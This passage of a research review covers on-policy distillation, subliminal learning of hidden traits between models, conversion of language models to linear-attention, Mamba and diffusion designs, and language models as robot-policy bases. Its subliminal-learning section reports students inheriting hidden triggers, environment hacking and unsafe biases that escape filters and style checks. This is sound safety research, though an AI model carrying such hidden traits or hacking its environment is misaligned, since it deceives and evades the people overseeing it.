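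Something similar happens in newer experiments on agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), a smaller student that began much weaker overtook its larger teacher during on-policy distillation, then lost much of its lead. The teacher's corrections mostly fixed mistakes at first, but later they mostly made the student worse at things it did better than the teacher. The paper proposes dropping the correction wherever the student's attempt succeeded and the teacher would have made the student's action less likely. This requires knowing which attempts succeeded, so the student learns from task outcomes as well as from its teacher.

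In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student model with 8 billion weights outscored its teacher, which has 30 billion, after a modified form of on-policy distillation. The student averaged 76.1% on six tests and the teacher 73.8%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored lower than the teacher. However, the teacher's size overstates its advantage, because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, as "A3B" in its name indicates.

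A student can outperform its teacher partly because it doesn't have to copy everything. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) reports that distilled diffusion models often beat their teachers, and suggests that the students concentrate on likely outputs while the teachers try to cover every possibility. Always giving a teacher's most common answer, as described earlier, has the same advantage.

Developers at the frontier may have no better teacher than the model they are training. One solution is to show a copy of the model the correct answer and use that copy as the teacher. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that this made five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families worse on long chains of reasoning. Qwen3-32B also got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines Lab simply trained it on its own written answers,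 perhaps because every finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution and the errors build up.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher's preference for an animal passed to a student through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated and extended the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

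The teacher is an ordinary chat model that has been told, for example, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It continues 30,000 lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list, and 10,000 of the remaining answers become training data for the student, a fresh copy of the same model. A control student trains on numbers from a model that wasn't told this. The researchers then ask both students for their favourite animal.

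In many cases, students named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. The largest effects involved politicians. A version of Qwen2.5 named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to admire him. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, students named the animal less often than the control did. Gemma 3 showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Training on chess moves also passed on the preferences, but generally less well than training on numbers.

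The control matters because training on number lists can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the teacher's preference. Even with the control, the measurements need care, because after training on numbers from animal-loving teachers, Qwen gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the case in which teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any given text, its outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student that learns to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, takes a first step proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

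d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

and a square can't be negative. The subject of the text makes no difference. As long as the trait has some effect on how the teacher continues lists of numbers, learning to continue them in the same way moves the student's weights partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait.

If the student starts from different weights, its own table K replaces one of the two Js, and the overlap becomes (Kd) · (Jd), which can be positive, negative or zero. If the student has a different architecture, d doesn't describe a possible change to its weights.

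The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps needn't stay aligned, particularly when the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the alignment persisted and helped to pass on the trait.

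In chat models, the hidden signal may be fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that vector from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. Adding the vector helped a model predict number lists written by a copy of itself that had been given the instruction, but a vector from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists. This would explain why most early attempts to pass traits between different models failed.

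*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass on more than a favourite animal. Its students also inherited the ability to predict the outputs of a randomly generated network, better letter-counting, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment. Students can therefore inherit abilities as well as faults this way, although the results depended closely on the exact set-up. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment also passes to the student during on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores its tokens.

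### Whether hidden traits cross between models

Some researchers concluded from the early failures that the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it writes numbers, so only a student with the same internal structure can pick up the trait from them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions.

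They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. The published Pythia models include versions that differ only in the order of the training data, and the team retrained two more with different starting weights. For each pairing, they trained many students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a higher probability for the teacher's animal than any control student had:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
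|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every share is far above what chance would produce, so the common start isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much larger. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students had become worse at ordinary language, which a developer would notice.

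On-policy distillation narrowed the gap. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and a teacher built from a different model sometimes passed on more of it than one built from the same model as the student. But this method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every token, including the names of animals, even if no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the apparently hidden signal between different models may therefore be explicit in the teacher's probabilities, which a text filter doesn't check.

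Results are mixed for other ways of passing traits between models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that a trait can pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, but detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between models than within one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a method in which a model with a hidden instruction selects examples from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. Traits encoded in that selection did reach unrelated students. Ordinary sentences have meanings that all language models share, so they may pass traits between unrelated models better than numbers do.

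This suggests that hidden traits would be a smaller problem for a successor with a different architecture than for a direct descendant, though the successor could still inherit some. The evidence covers only modest differences between models. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers that predict the next token, and nobody in these experiments passed a trait to a diffusion model, a world model or a learner without text. The training method also matters, and a successor trained on filtered text from a language model is probably safer than one trained to match the model's probabilities. A system made by converting a language model keeps most of the old weights, so it is closer to the case covered by the theorem, even if its architecture is different.

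### Mistakes and habits of style

A student model can inherit its teacher's ordinary errors without any hidden channel. If a teacher gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a perfect copy will be wrong just as often, and a student that always gives the teacher's most common answer will be wrong every time. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL, a measure of how far the student's outputs diverge from the teacher's, "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That prevents the student from exploiting a badly designed reward, but if the teacher is confidently wrong, the student is rewarded for the same wrong answer. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student can inherit its teacher's bias even when the text it trains on has none.

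Adding real text or a verifier can correct some of these errors. A loss of variety is harder to notice because it can raise accuracy. According to *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), training with reverse KL may make a student favor a few of the answers its teacher prefers, especially when the teacher is uncertain. In the tea example, the student that had almost stopped using "mug" would still do well on a test that accepted "cup".

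Student models also learn a stronger model's style more easily than its knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab cites work by Gudibande and colleagues in which students picked up the stronger model's manner and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. A reader who judges such a student by how its answers sound will overestimate what it has learned.

Checking a teacher's style wouldn't reveal its hidden traits, either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), teachers with an unsafe bias wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, while the original model's ran to about 65, so a program could tell the two apart perfectly just by counting words. But control teachers without the bias wrote in the same terse style, and in tasks with several turns their students behaved almost normally. The unsafe teachers' visible actions were, if anything, more cautious than the original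 model's, so a student that copied only those actions should have become safer.

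## Experiments that move a trained language model into a different architecture

Distillation can train a new model to imitate an existing one without copying any of its weights. In a conversion, a developer instead copies a trained model, replaces some of its parts with parts of a different design, and uses distillation or further training to restore the abilities this damages. How well those abilities recover shows how much they depend on the architecture in which the model learned them.

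Most conversions replace attention layers, because the memory these layers need grows with the length of the text.

### How attention stores a text

For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The value holds information that later tokens may use, the key serves as its label, and the query determines which labels count as a match. At token t, the layer compares the current query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every token so far and outputs a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

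oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d).

Suppose a text gives the room numbers of three people: Anna is in 5, Ben in 9 and Cara in 4. Their keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each value is the room number. To look up Anna's room, the model uses the query (10, 0). Without scaling by √d, the query's dot products with the three keys are 10, 0 and 6. The exponentials turn these into weights of 98.2% for Anna, 1.8% for Cara and almost nothing for Ben, so the output is 4.98. This method, called softmax attention, is good at picking out one item, but the model has to keep every key and value for as long as the text continues.

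Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where the function φ acts on the query and the key separately. It usually drops the division too. The query can then move outside the sum:

oₜ = Σᵢ (φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = Sₜφ(qₜ), where Sₜ = Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ.

The state Sₜ is a table of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is. At each token, the layer adds vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ to the state and can then discard the key and the value.

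The drawback is that stored values can interfere with each other. In the example, if φ leaves its input unchanged, the state after Anna and Ben is (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Adding Cara changes the state to (7.4, 12.2), and the same query then returns 7.4. Values stay separate only if their keys are at right angles to each other, and there can be at most d such keys.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer form of linear attention, corrects the state's existing answer for a key when it stores a new one:

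Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁(I − βkₜkₜᵀ) + βvₜkₜᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, α controls how fast old content fades, and β controls how strongly the layer writes. If both α and β are 1, storing Cara changes (5, 9) to (1.28, 4.04). Looking up Cara then returns exactly 4, but looking up Anna returns 1.28. This update makes recent items easier to read back and older ones harder.

Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in some layers. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, kept it in 9 of the 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and put Gated DeltaNet in the other 27. If F of a model's L layers keep full attention, the memory for a text of n tokens is roughly proportional to

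F·n·d + (L − F)·d².

Only the first term grows with the length of the text, and reducing F from 36 to 9 cuts that term to a quarter. Each attention layer in Qwen3-4B stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a text of 32,768 tokens takes up about 4.8 gigabytes in the original model and about 1.2 gigabytes in the nine remaining layers. Raje and colleagues measured roughly the expected fourfold saving at 128,000 tokens, where the fixed states account for very little of the memory.

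### The usual method of conversion

Several later teams built on the recipe in *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025). The new model (the student) copies all the weights outside the attention layers from the trained model (the teacher). It also copies the weights that compute queries, keys and values wherever its new layers have a matching place for them. Each new layer then trains separately, on the same input as the attention layer it replaces, until it gives nearly the same output. Next, the whole student trains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss. In the final stage, the student trains on longer texts without the teacher.

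Goldstein and colleagues removed all the attention from versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights. Each conversion took 350 to 700 million training tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models had needed. Converting the largest model cost under $2,000. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 83.4% to 77.5%, while its scores on several easier tests barely changed or went up.

In one failed attempt, Goldstein and colleagues filled the new layers with random weights instead of copied ones. The resulting model was worse but still "surprisingly reasonable". They take this as a sign that most factual knowledge is in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which conversion leaves in place. Those layers still had to adapt, because freezing them during distillation made the model considerably worse. Skipping the layer-by-layer matching also made it worse,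 and longer training didn't make up for it.

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) added an intermediate step when converting Pythia-1B into a model based on Mamba, another design with a fixed-size state. They first trained a small network to serve as φ, so that linear attention imitated softmax attention as closely as possible. They then placed the result inside a Mamba layer, set the layer's additional parts to have no effect initially, and trained the model on ordinary text without the teacher's probabilities.

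After training on 10 billion tokens, about 3% of the number used to train the teacher, the student reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with the teacher's 13.86. (A perplexity of 14 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.) Distilling the teacher directly into Mamba gave a perplexity above 100. The comparison with the teacher may make the student look better than it is, because the test text came from the same collection of web pages as the student's training text.

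The student did much worse than its teacher on Lambada, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, scoring 32.7% to the teacher's 42.1%. In about 80% of the passages, the missing word has already appeared, so a model that can look back at earlier words has an advantage. On the same chip, the student wrote 8.5 times as fast as its teacher after 16,000 tokens of context, but only two-thirds as fast after 1,000.

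Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, kept a quarter of the attention layers and chose them by experiment. They replaced one layer at a time and measured how much the model lost in recalling facts from a text and how much it lost in commonsense reasoning. The layers they kept were those with the largest loss of recall relative to the loss of commonsense. They then tested conversions of Qwen3-1.7B on finding a fact hidden in a long text:

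| Attention layers kept | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 38.6% |
| A quarter, chosen by experiment | 94.9% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| A quarter, evenly spaced | 78.1% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| None | 64.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

All four models scored similarly on commonsense questions, between 54.0 and 58.5, so a developer who tested only those would hardly notice that the attention-free model had lost the ability to use a long text. The hybrids beat the original at 128,000 tokens partly because Chen and colleagues also changed how the model represents each token's position, which helped it handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

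### Letting the converted model practise

Even a hybrid that passes short tests can fail when it writes at length. Raje and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in the state, which is the only record most of the layers have of the earlier text. If the student writes a wrong token, that token becomes part of the text and also changes the state. Later predictions start from a slightly wrong state, and new errors add to the old ones. Distillation on fixed texts never exposes the student to such states, and students trained that way sometimes ended up repeating themselves or writing unrelated prose.

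On-policy distillation gives the student the missing practice by training it on text it generates itself. Raje and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens in all. They used the first 100 million to train each new layer to match the attention layer it had replaced. They then trained the whole student to match the teacher's probabilities on existing text, first on 600 million tokens in passages of 4,000 tokens, then on 300 million in passages of 32,000.

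The last 2 billion tokens went to on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher. The student's answers were initially limited to 512 tokens. This limit doubled whenever the student stopped getting closer to the teacher, until it reached 32,000. The mathematics problems also became harder during this stage.

The team converted both Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi:

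| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 32,000 tokens | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Mathematics, average | 81.1% | 67.6% | 77.3% | 72.2% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 92.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 73.8% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2024, eight attempts | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Commonsense and general knowledge | 68.6% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 58.0% |

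Both students matched their teachers' average retrieval score, but one kept only 83% of the mathematics score and the other 93%. On the AIME competition problems, their scores fell much more when they had one attempt than when they had eight. They could apparently still find most of the solutions, but less reliably.

The best earlier converted model in the comparison kept 68% of its teacher's retrieval score. Its teacher was a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Chen and colleagues had earlier converted the same Qwen3-4B, and their model kept 58%. They trained it only on web pages, whereas the last stage of the new method included artificial retrieval exercises of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

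Practice on those exercises probably accounts for some of the gain. When several numbers were hidden in 32,000 tokens, the MiMo student found all of them and its teacher found 76.2%. A conversion that only preserved the teacher's ability wouldn't produce that improvement. Although the student fully recovered its teacher's average score, it did worse at picking out one number among several with different labels, scoring 83.8% against the teacher's 92.8%.

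The mathematics results have a better control. Raje and colleagues started from the same half-converted Qwen3-4B and trained two more students on the same mixture of subjects, one using existing texts and the other using answers written by the teacher. After 400 million tokens, these two students scored 17.1% and 17.5% on AIME 2024, while the student trained on its own writing scored 33.3%.

With this method, the Qwen student lost some general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 70.1% to 57.2%, and its average on the commonsense and knowledge tests fell to 87% of the teacher's. Chen and colleagues' conversion of the same model had kept 94% of that average. A developer may have to choose which of the old model's abilities to focus the training on.

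### Removing all attention and changing the objective

Boesch, Wee and Stranzl (2026) attempted a more drastic change in *DreamingGoose*. They replaced every attention layer in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B with a form of Gated DeltaNet and changed the objective from predicting the next token to filling in masked tokens. They know of no earlier conversion that did both.

The architecture changed first. The new layers started from random weights and learned to imitate the attention layers, then the complete student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. All the inherited weights stayed frozen. The student then received a second set of layers that read the text backwards, because a model that fills in blanks needs to use the text after them. Training on masked text began once these layers were in place.

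The students learned to predict little except text that resembled their training material. On the passages used for distillation, the 8-billion-weight student's most likely next token matched the teacher's 78% of the time. On new passages from the same source, it matched 54% of the time, and the student's perplexity was 2.3 times the teacher's. Its perplexity was about 18 times the teacher's on other English prose and about 900 times the teacher's on computer code.

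To test recall, Boesch and colleagues gave each model a list of 4, 8 or 16 pairs of tokens, then repeated the first token of one pair and checked whether the model supplied its partner. The original models were right between 34% and 58% of the time, while both converted students scored 0.0%. When the researchers shuffled the pairs but still scored the old partners, the original models' scores dropped to between 2.5% and 10.5%, so they had mostly been using the list.

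They had already lost this ability before the objective switched to masked text, so the switch can't be the cause. The conversion hadn't taught the new layers to recall the pairs, though this kind of layer is large enough to hold them. When the researchers trained it from scratch on an artificial recall task with 16 pairs, it got 99.6% right.

Training on masked text alone didn't restore recall, so the researchers added exercises. Each had a list of pairs, then a stretch of ordinary text, then questions about the list. The stretch of text got longer as training went on. When it grew on a fixed timetable, only one of three runs with the smaller model learned anything, and that run reached 55%. The timetable lengthened the text before the other two runs had mastered short stretches.

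The researchers then let the gap grow only while the model's recent accuracy was at least 60%. With the same random seeds, all three runs succeeded, scoring 97%, 98% and 97%. With a model of 8 billion weights, two of three runs succeeded, scoring 90% and 78%. In those two, accuracy stayed near zero for thousands of steps before rising abruptly, at about step 6,500 in one and 11,000 in the other. The third run's accuracy hadn't started to rise when training stopped at step 16,000, so it may only have needed more training.

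The successful models all scored 0.000 when the task used tokens that had never appeared in the exercises. Another run, which drew new pairs from a pool of 128 tokens for every batch, produced a model that could match any tokens in the pool but none outside it, so memorising particular pairs does not alone explain the limit. The exercises had restored a much narrower skill than a general ability to look things up.

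### Why the two results can't be compared directly

These papers don't establish that a hybrid keeps recall and an attention-free model loses it, because they differ in too many other ways. Raje and colleagues used 3 billion tokens and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. For the change of architecture, Boesch and colleagues trained the student models on about 30 million tokens in passages of 256, repeating 2.4 million different tokens about 13 times. They also froze the copied weights and initialized the new layers randomly, two choices that had worsened the results for Goldstein and colleagues.

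The training objectives also differed, as one set of student models kept predicting the next token while the other had to learn to fill in blanks. The recall tests were different too, and only Raje and colleagues trained students on text the students had generated.

The table from Chen and colleagues is better evidence about attention, because the training recipe there was largely the same and the attention-free student still fell to 2% at 32,000 tokens. But that student had no on-policy training. Training an attention-free student on the full 3 billion tokens, including the 2 billion it generates itself, would show how much of the drop comes from the lack of attention and how much from the lack of on-policy training.

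Boesch and colleagues also converted a Qwen2.5 programming model with 7 billion weights into a hybrid that keeps every fourth attention layer and fills in masked text block by block. They copied attention weights into the new layers and trained on 700 million tokens. The student's perplexity was still about 4.1 times its teacher's, and the text it generated began coherently but then became repetitive. Keeping some attention layers isn't enough to make such a conversion work, though this model too had far less training than the hybrids that predict the next token.

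### From next-token prediction to filling in blanks

Most conversions to diffusion keep the attention layers and change only the objective, with much better results. In masked diffusion, the fill-in-the-blanks training described earlier, the loss for a text with a share t of its tokens blanked out is

−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens),

where the sum covers the blanked positions. Dividing by t makes up for the smaller number of blanks when t is small. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a share of 10% gives about 100 terms with a weight of 10, and a share of 50% gives about 500 with a weight of 2.

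In a next-token model, the output at each position predicts the token at the next position, and the converted model can even keep this arrangement. *Don't Retrain, Align* shifts the outputs by one place when it fills in blanks, so the layer that produces the probabilities doesn't have to learn a new arrangement.

A sudden change of objective can still destroy much of what a model knows. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, made the change gradual by dividing the text into blocks. The model fills in the blanks one block at a time and can see all the earlier blocks. With a block size of one token, this is ordinary next-token prediction. They therefore started at one and increased the block size to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, which made the whole passage a single block. After training at that size for a long time, they reduced it to about 32, because small blocks let the model write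 faster.

They applied this to two models from Ant Group, Ling-mini and Ling-flash. The larger conversion has 100 billion weights, while earlier conversions had between 7 and 30 billion. The larger conversion averaged 73.18 over 47 tests, compared with 72.15 for the original Ling-flash. The smaller conversion, with 16 billion weights, scored 64.34, compared with 65.77 for the original Ling-mini.

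Some scores on hard problems fell sharply, which the averages don't show. The smaller model dropped from 47.7% to 36.7% on the AIME 2025 competition and from 79.9% to 64.2% on a set of logic puzzles. It improved on other tests, including from 54.0% to 70.9% on one that involves using software tools. The converted models also went through their own training on instructions and preferences, so the change of objective may not explain all of these differences.

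Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma, another large conversion, from a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). It fills in blocks of 256 tokens and finalizes about 20 tokens in each pass through the network, which lets one chip generate around 1,500 tokens per second. It can still write from left to right, only slightly worse than before, so it evidently kept much of the original model's ability.

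DiffusionGemma is about four times as fast as a Gemma 4 model of similar size but scores lower on MMLU and programming, according to The Decoder's article *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. Google recommends it for uses where speed matters more than quality.

The Sigma models in Mardani (2026), *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, also start from the weights of next-token models. They have 3 and 8 billion weights and learn to remove random noise added to the lists of numbers that represent tokens, rather than to fill in blanked-out tokens. They are competitive with masked diffusion models on standard mathematics and programming tests.

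A developer who only wants faster text generation may not need to convert the model. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) leaves the next-token model intact and adds a small set of weights that propose several tokens at once. The combined system produces text up to three times as fast with no loss of quality. A version with 8 billion weights beat the much larger DiffusionGemma on every test of tool use, programming and long texts in the comparison. This favours keeping the old model as it is, at least while left-to-right models remain stronger.

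### What conversion saves

Conversions need very little training compared with the models they start from:

| Conversion | Training tokens | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to an attention-free model | 0.35–0.7 billion | Under 0.005% |
| Qwen3 to a hybrid, with attention layers chosen by experiment | 2.3 billion | Under 0.01% |
| Qwen3-4B to a hybrid, with on-policy distillation | 3 billion | Under 0.02% |
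| Pythia-1B to a Mamba-based model | 10 billion | About 3% |
| Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma | – | Under 10% |

Token counts somewhat understate the compute and time needed, because distillation also runs the teacher and on-policy training has to wait for the student to generate text. The counts also vary widely. Chen and colleagues list an earlier hybrid that took 400 billion tokens. Raje and colleagues describe one with 8 billion weights that reasons well over long texts but keeps half of its attention layers. It took 150 billion tokens, close to the 160 billion that a standard rule gives for training a model of that size from scratch, although developers now usually train for much longer.

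The conversion to diffusion that took the least compute used on-policy distillation. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* reports turning Qwen3 into a diffusion model with 8 billion weights using 66 million tokens and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Training iLLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than 100,000 times as much, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per weight per token.

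However, the cheaply converted model was worse than the original. It scored 18.6% on AIME 2024 when asked to reason at length, and a version specialised in mathematics scored 50.0%. In Raje and colleagues' tests, the unconverted Qwen3-4B, which has half as many weights, scored 73.8%. The test conditions may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

As with ImageNet, only teams that can download the original model save anything. Any other team would do better to train the new design directly, unless it also wanted the transformer.

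Training from scratch may also produce a better model. Chen and colleagues say that converted hybrids usually do worse than those trained from scratch. In their experiments, a small hybrid trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens found a hidden fact with 93.5% accuracy in texts 64 times as long as those it had trained on, which was better than their converted models did. They also say that large hybrids typically come from full pretraining, so most university groups can't build them.

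Diffusion models can also be trained without starting from a next-token model. Bie and colleagues point to LLaDA, which performed about as well as next-token models of its size. They say such models still trailed the best next-token models, which they attribute to smaller training sets and less mature software. According to The Decoder, the newer iLLaDA performs comparably to Qwen2.5, a family of next-token models from 2024. Still, conversion has made it possible to build diffusion models with far fewer resources and to build larger ones.

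### How different the new models are

All of these successors still closely resemble the models they came from. The converted Qwen3-4B has 4.55 billion weights, of which only 1.14 billion are in the new layers. The other three quarters are in parts whose design did not change. Every student model still divides text into the same tokens and produces a probability for each one. The diffusion models learn to predict missing tokens in a different order, but they learn from the same kind of data.

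The new layers do have one thing in common with the learners that Sutton and Javed want. Suppose a state S should return the value v for the key k, and its error is ½|Sk − v|². One step of ordinary training, with step size β, changes S to

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ.

Multiplying this out gives the Gated DeltaNet update without the fading factor α. Each of these layers therefore takes a small learning step at every token, with a step size the model can vary. But the state resets with each new text, and the weights stay fixed after training. The conversion experiments give no evidence that an existing model's weights could support a system that keeps what it learns from one task to the next.

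These experiments also don't test whether the weights would be useful to a learner without text. A table of word tokens is useless to a network that predicts video or chooses moves in a game, and the layer-by-layer matching works only because each new layer has an old one to imitate. Even when converting one language model into another, Goldstein and colleagues had to modify the new layers before the conversion went well. They found that mechanisms the teacher lacked helped the student little, probably because the training was too short for the student to learn to use them.

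This limits another use of conversion, trying out new architectures cheaply. Chen and colleagues recommend it for teams that can't afford full pretraining. But some components that seem important in pretraining had little or no effect in Goldstein and colleagues' conversions. A design that resembles the transformer is likely to do well in such a trial, while a better design that works differently could fail.

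## Experiments with language models as the starting point for agents and robots

A robot controller is a harder test of inherited weights than another language model, because it has to produce movements instead of text. Many controllers nevertheless start from a vision-language model, a language model joined to a network that processes images. Developers attach a small network that turns the model's internal activity into motor commands, then train the combined system on demonstrations, mostly recorded while people operated the robot.

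A language model can also set an agent's practice tasks, score its attempts, or write the captions that let people steer a video model with words. In each case, if the benefit fades as the agent gathers its own experience, the language model makes the successor cheaper to build but isn't required.

### The same robot policy with and without inherited weights

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned three vision-language models into policies, the part of an agent that chooses its actions. They trained each policy twice, starting once from the model's weights and once from random weights. On Calvin, a simulated tabletop, they trained the policies in three scenes and tested them on chains of five tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. For SimplerEnv, they trained the policies on recordings of a real robot and tested them on four tasks in simulation.

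| Model | Calvin, inherited weights | Calvin, random weights | SimplerEnv, inherited weights | SimplerEnv, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 3.86 of 5 | 1.38 of 5 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 4.06 of 5 | 1.77 of 5 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion weights | 3.51 of 5 | 1.13 of 5 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similarly large gains in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, which tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three benchmarks, each with two different networks for producing the movements. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 humanoid tasks, starting from inherited rather than random weights raised success from 20.3% to 49.5% with the simpler network and from 30.1% to 51.7% with the more powerful one. The more powerful network improved results much more from random weights than from inherited ones, so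 the size of the gain depends partly on the rest of the design.

Neither study shows that the inherited weights are required. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions with the same settings, including a learning rate they had chosen by testing pretrained models. The version that started from random weights might have needed different settings or much longer training, as in the ImageNet case. Starting from random weights also removes everything the model had learned from images, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from text.

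Zhang and colleagues argue that vision matters more than language. When they froze the image-processing part of the smaller Qwen model during robot training, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 2.86, while freezing the table that represents words left the score at 3.85. But freezing a part tests whether it has to change for the new job, not whether its earlier training was useful. The word table may already have been good enough, and it holds only a small part of what the model learned from text.

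Starting with a better language model doesn't reliably produce a better robot. Across nine models, general ability correlated strongly with success on the Calvin benchmark (0.84) but slightly negatively with success on SimplerEnv (−0.36) and a third benchmark (−0.19). The smallest model, KosMos-2, had the highest SimplerEnv score.

Teaching the model to answer questions about robots didn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues tried seven versions with extra training of this sort, in skills such as pointing, judging distances and planning. All seven scored slightly lower on Calvin, including one that had improved by 60% on its own test questions. Lin and colleagues found that practice with planning questions raised success on a set of long tabletop tasks from 92.4% to 95.2% but lowered it on SimplerEnv from 45.8% to 37.8%.

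Training on robot actions can matter more than anything the original model had already learned. *SeeQ* (2026) built a value function on PaliGemma to choose among the movements that a robot's policy proposed. The policy alone hung up a shirt in 10 of 24 trials. With a value function trained only on that task, it succeeded in 8, and with one first trained on broad robot data, it succeeded in 22. The paper explains that PaliGemma had not been trained on robot actions, so the value function trained only on the task may have relied on irrelevant features of the images.

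### Whether the head start fades

The best evidence on this comes from a comparison between language models of different sizes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached the same untrained action network to models with 2 to 552 billion weights. They froze the models, so only the action network learned from the demonstrations, and they varied the number of demonstrations per task. These are the success rates on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks, one that depends on understanding the instruction and one that requires several steps in a row:

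| Demonstrations per task | Instruction tasks, 2 billion | Instruction tasks, 552 billion | Long tasks, 2 billion | Long tasks, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

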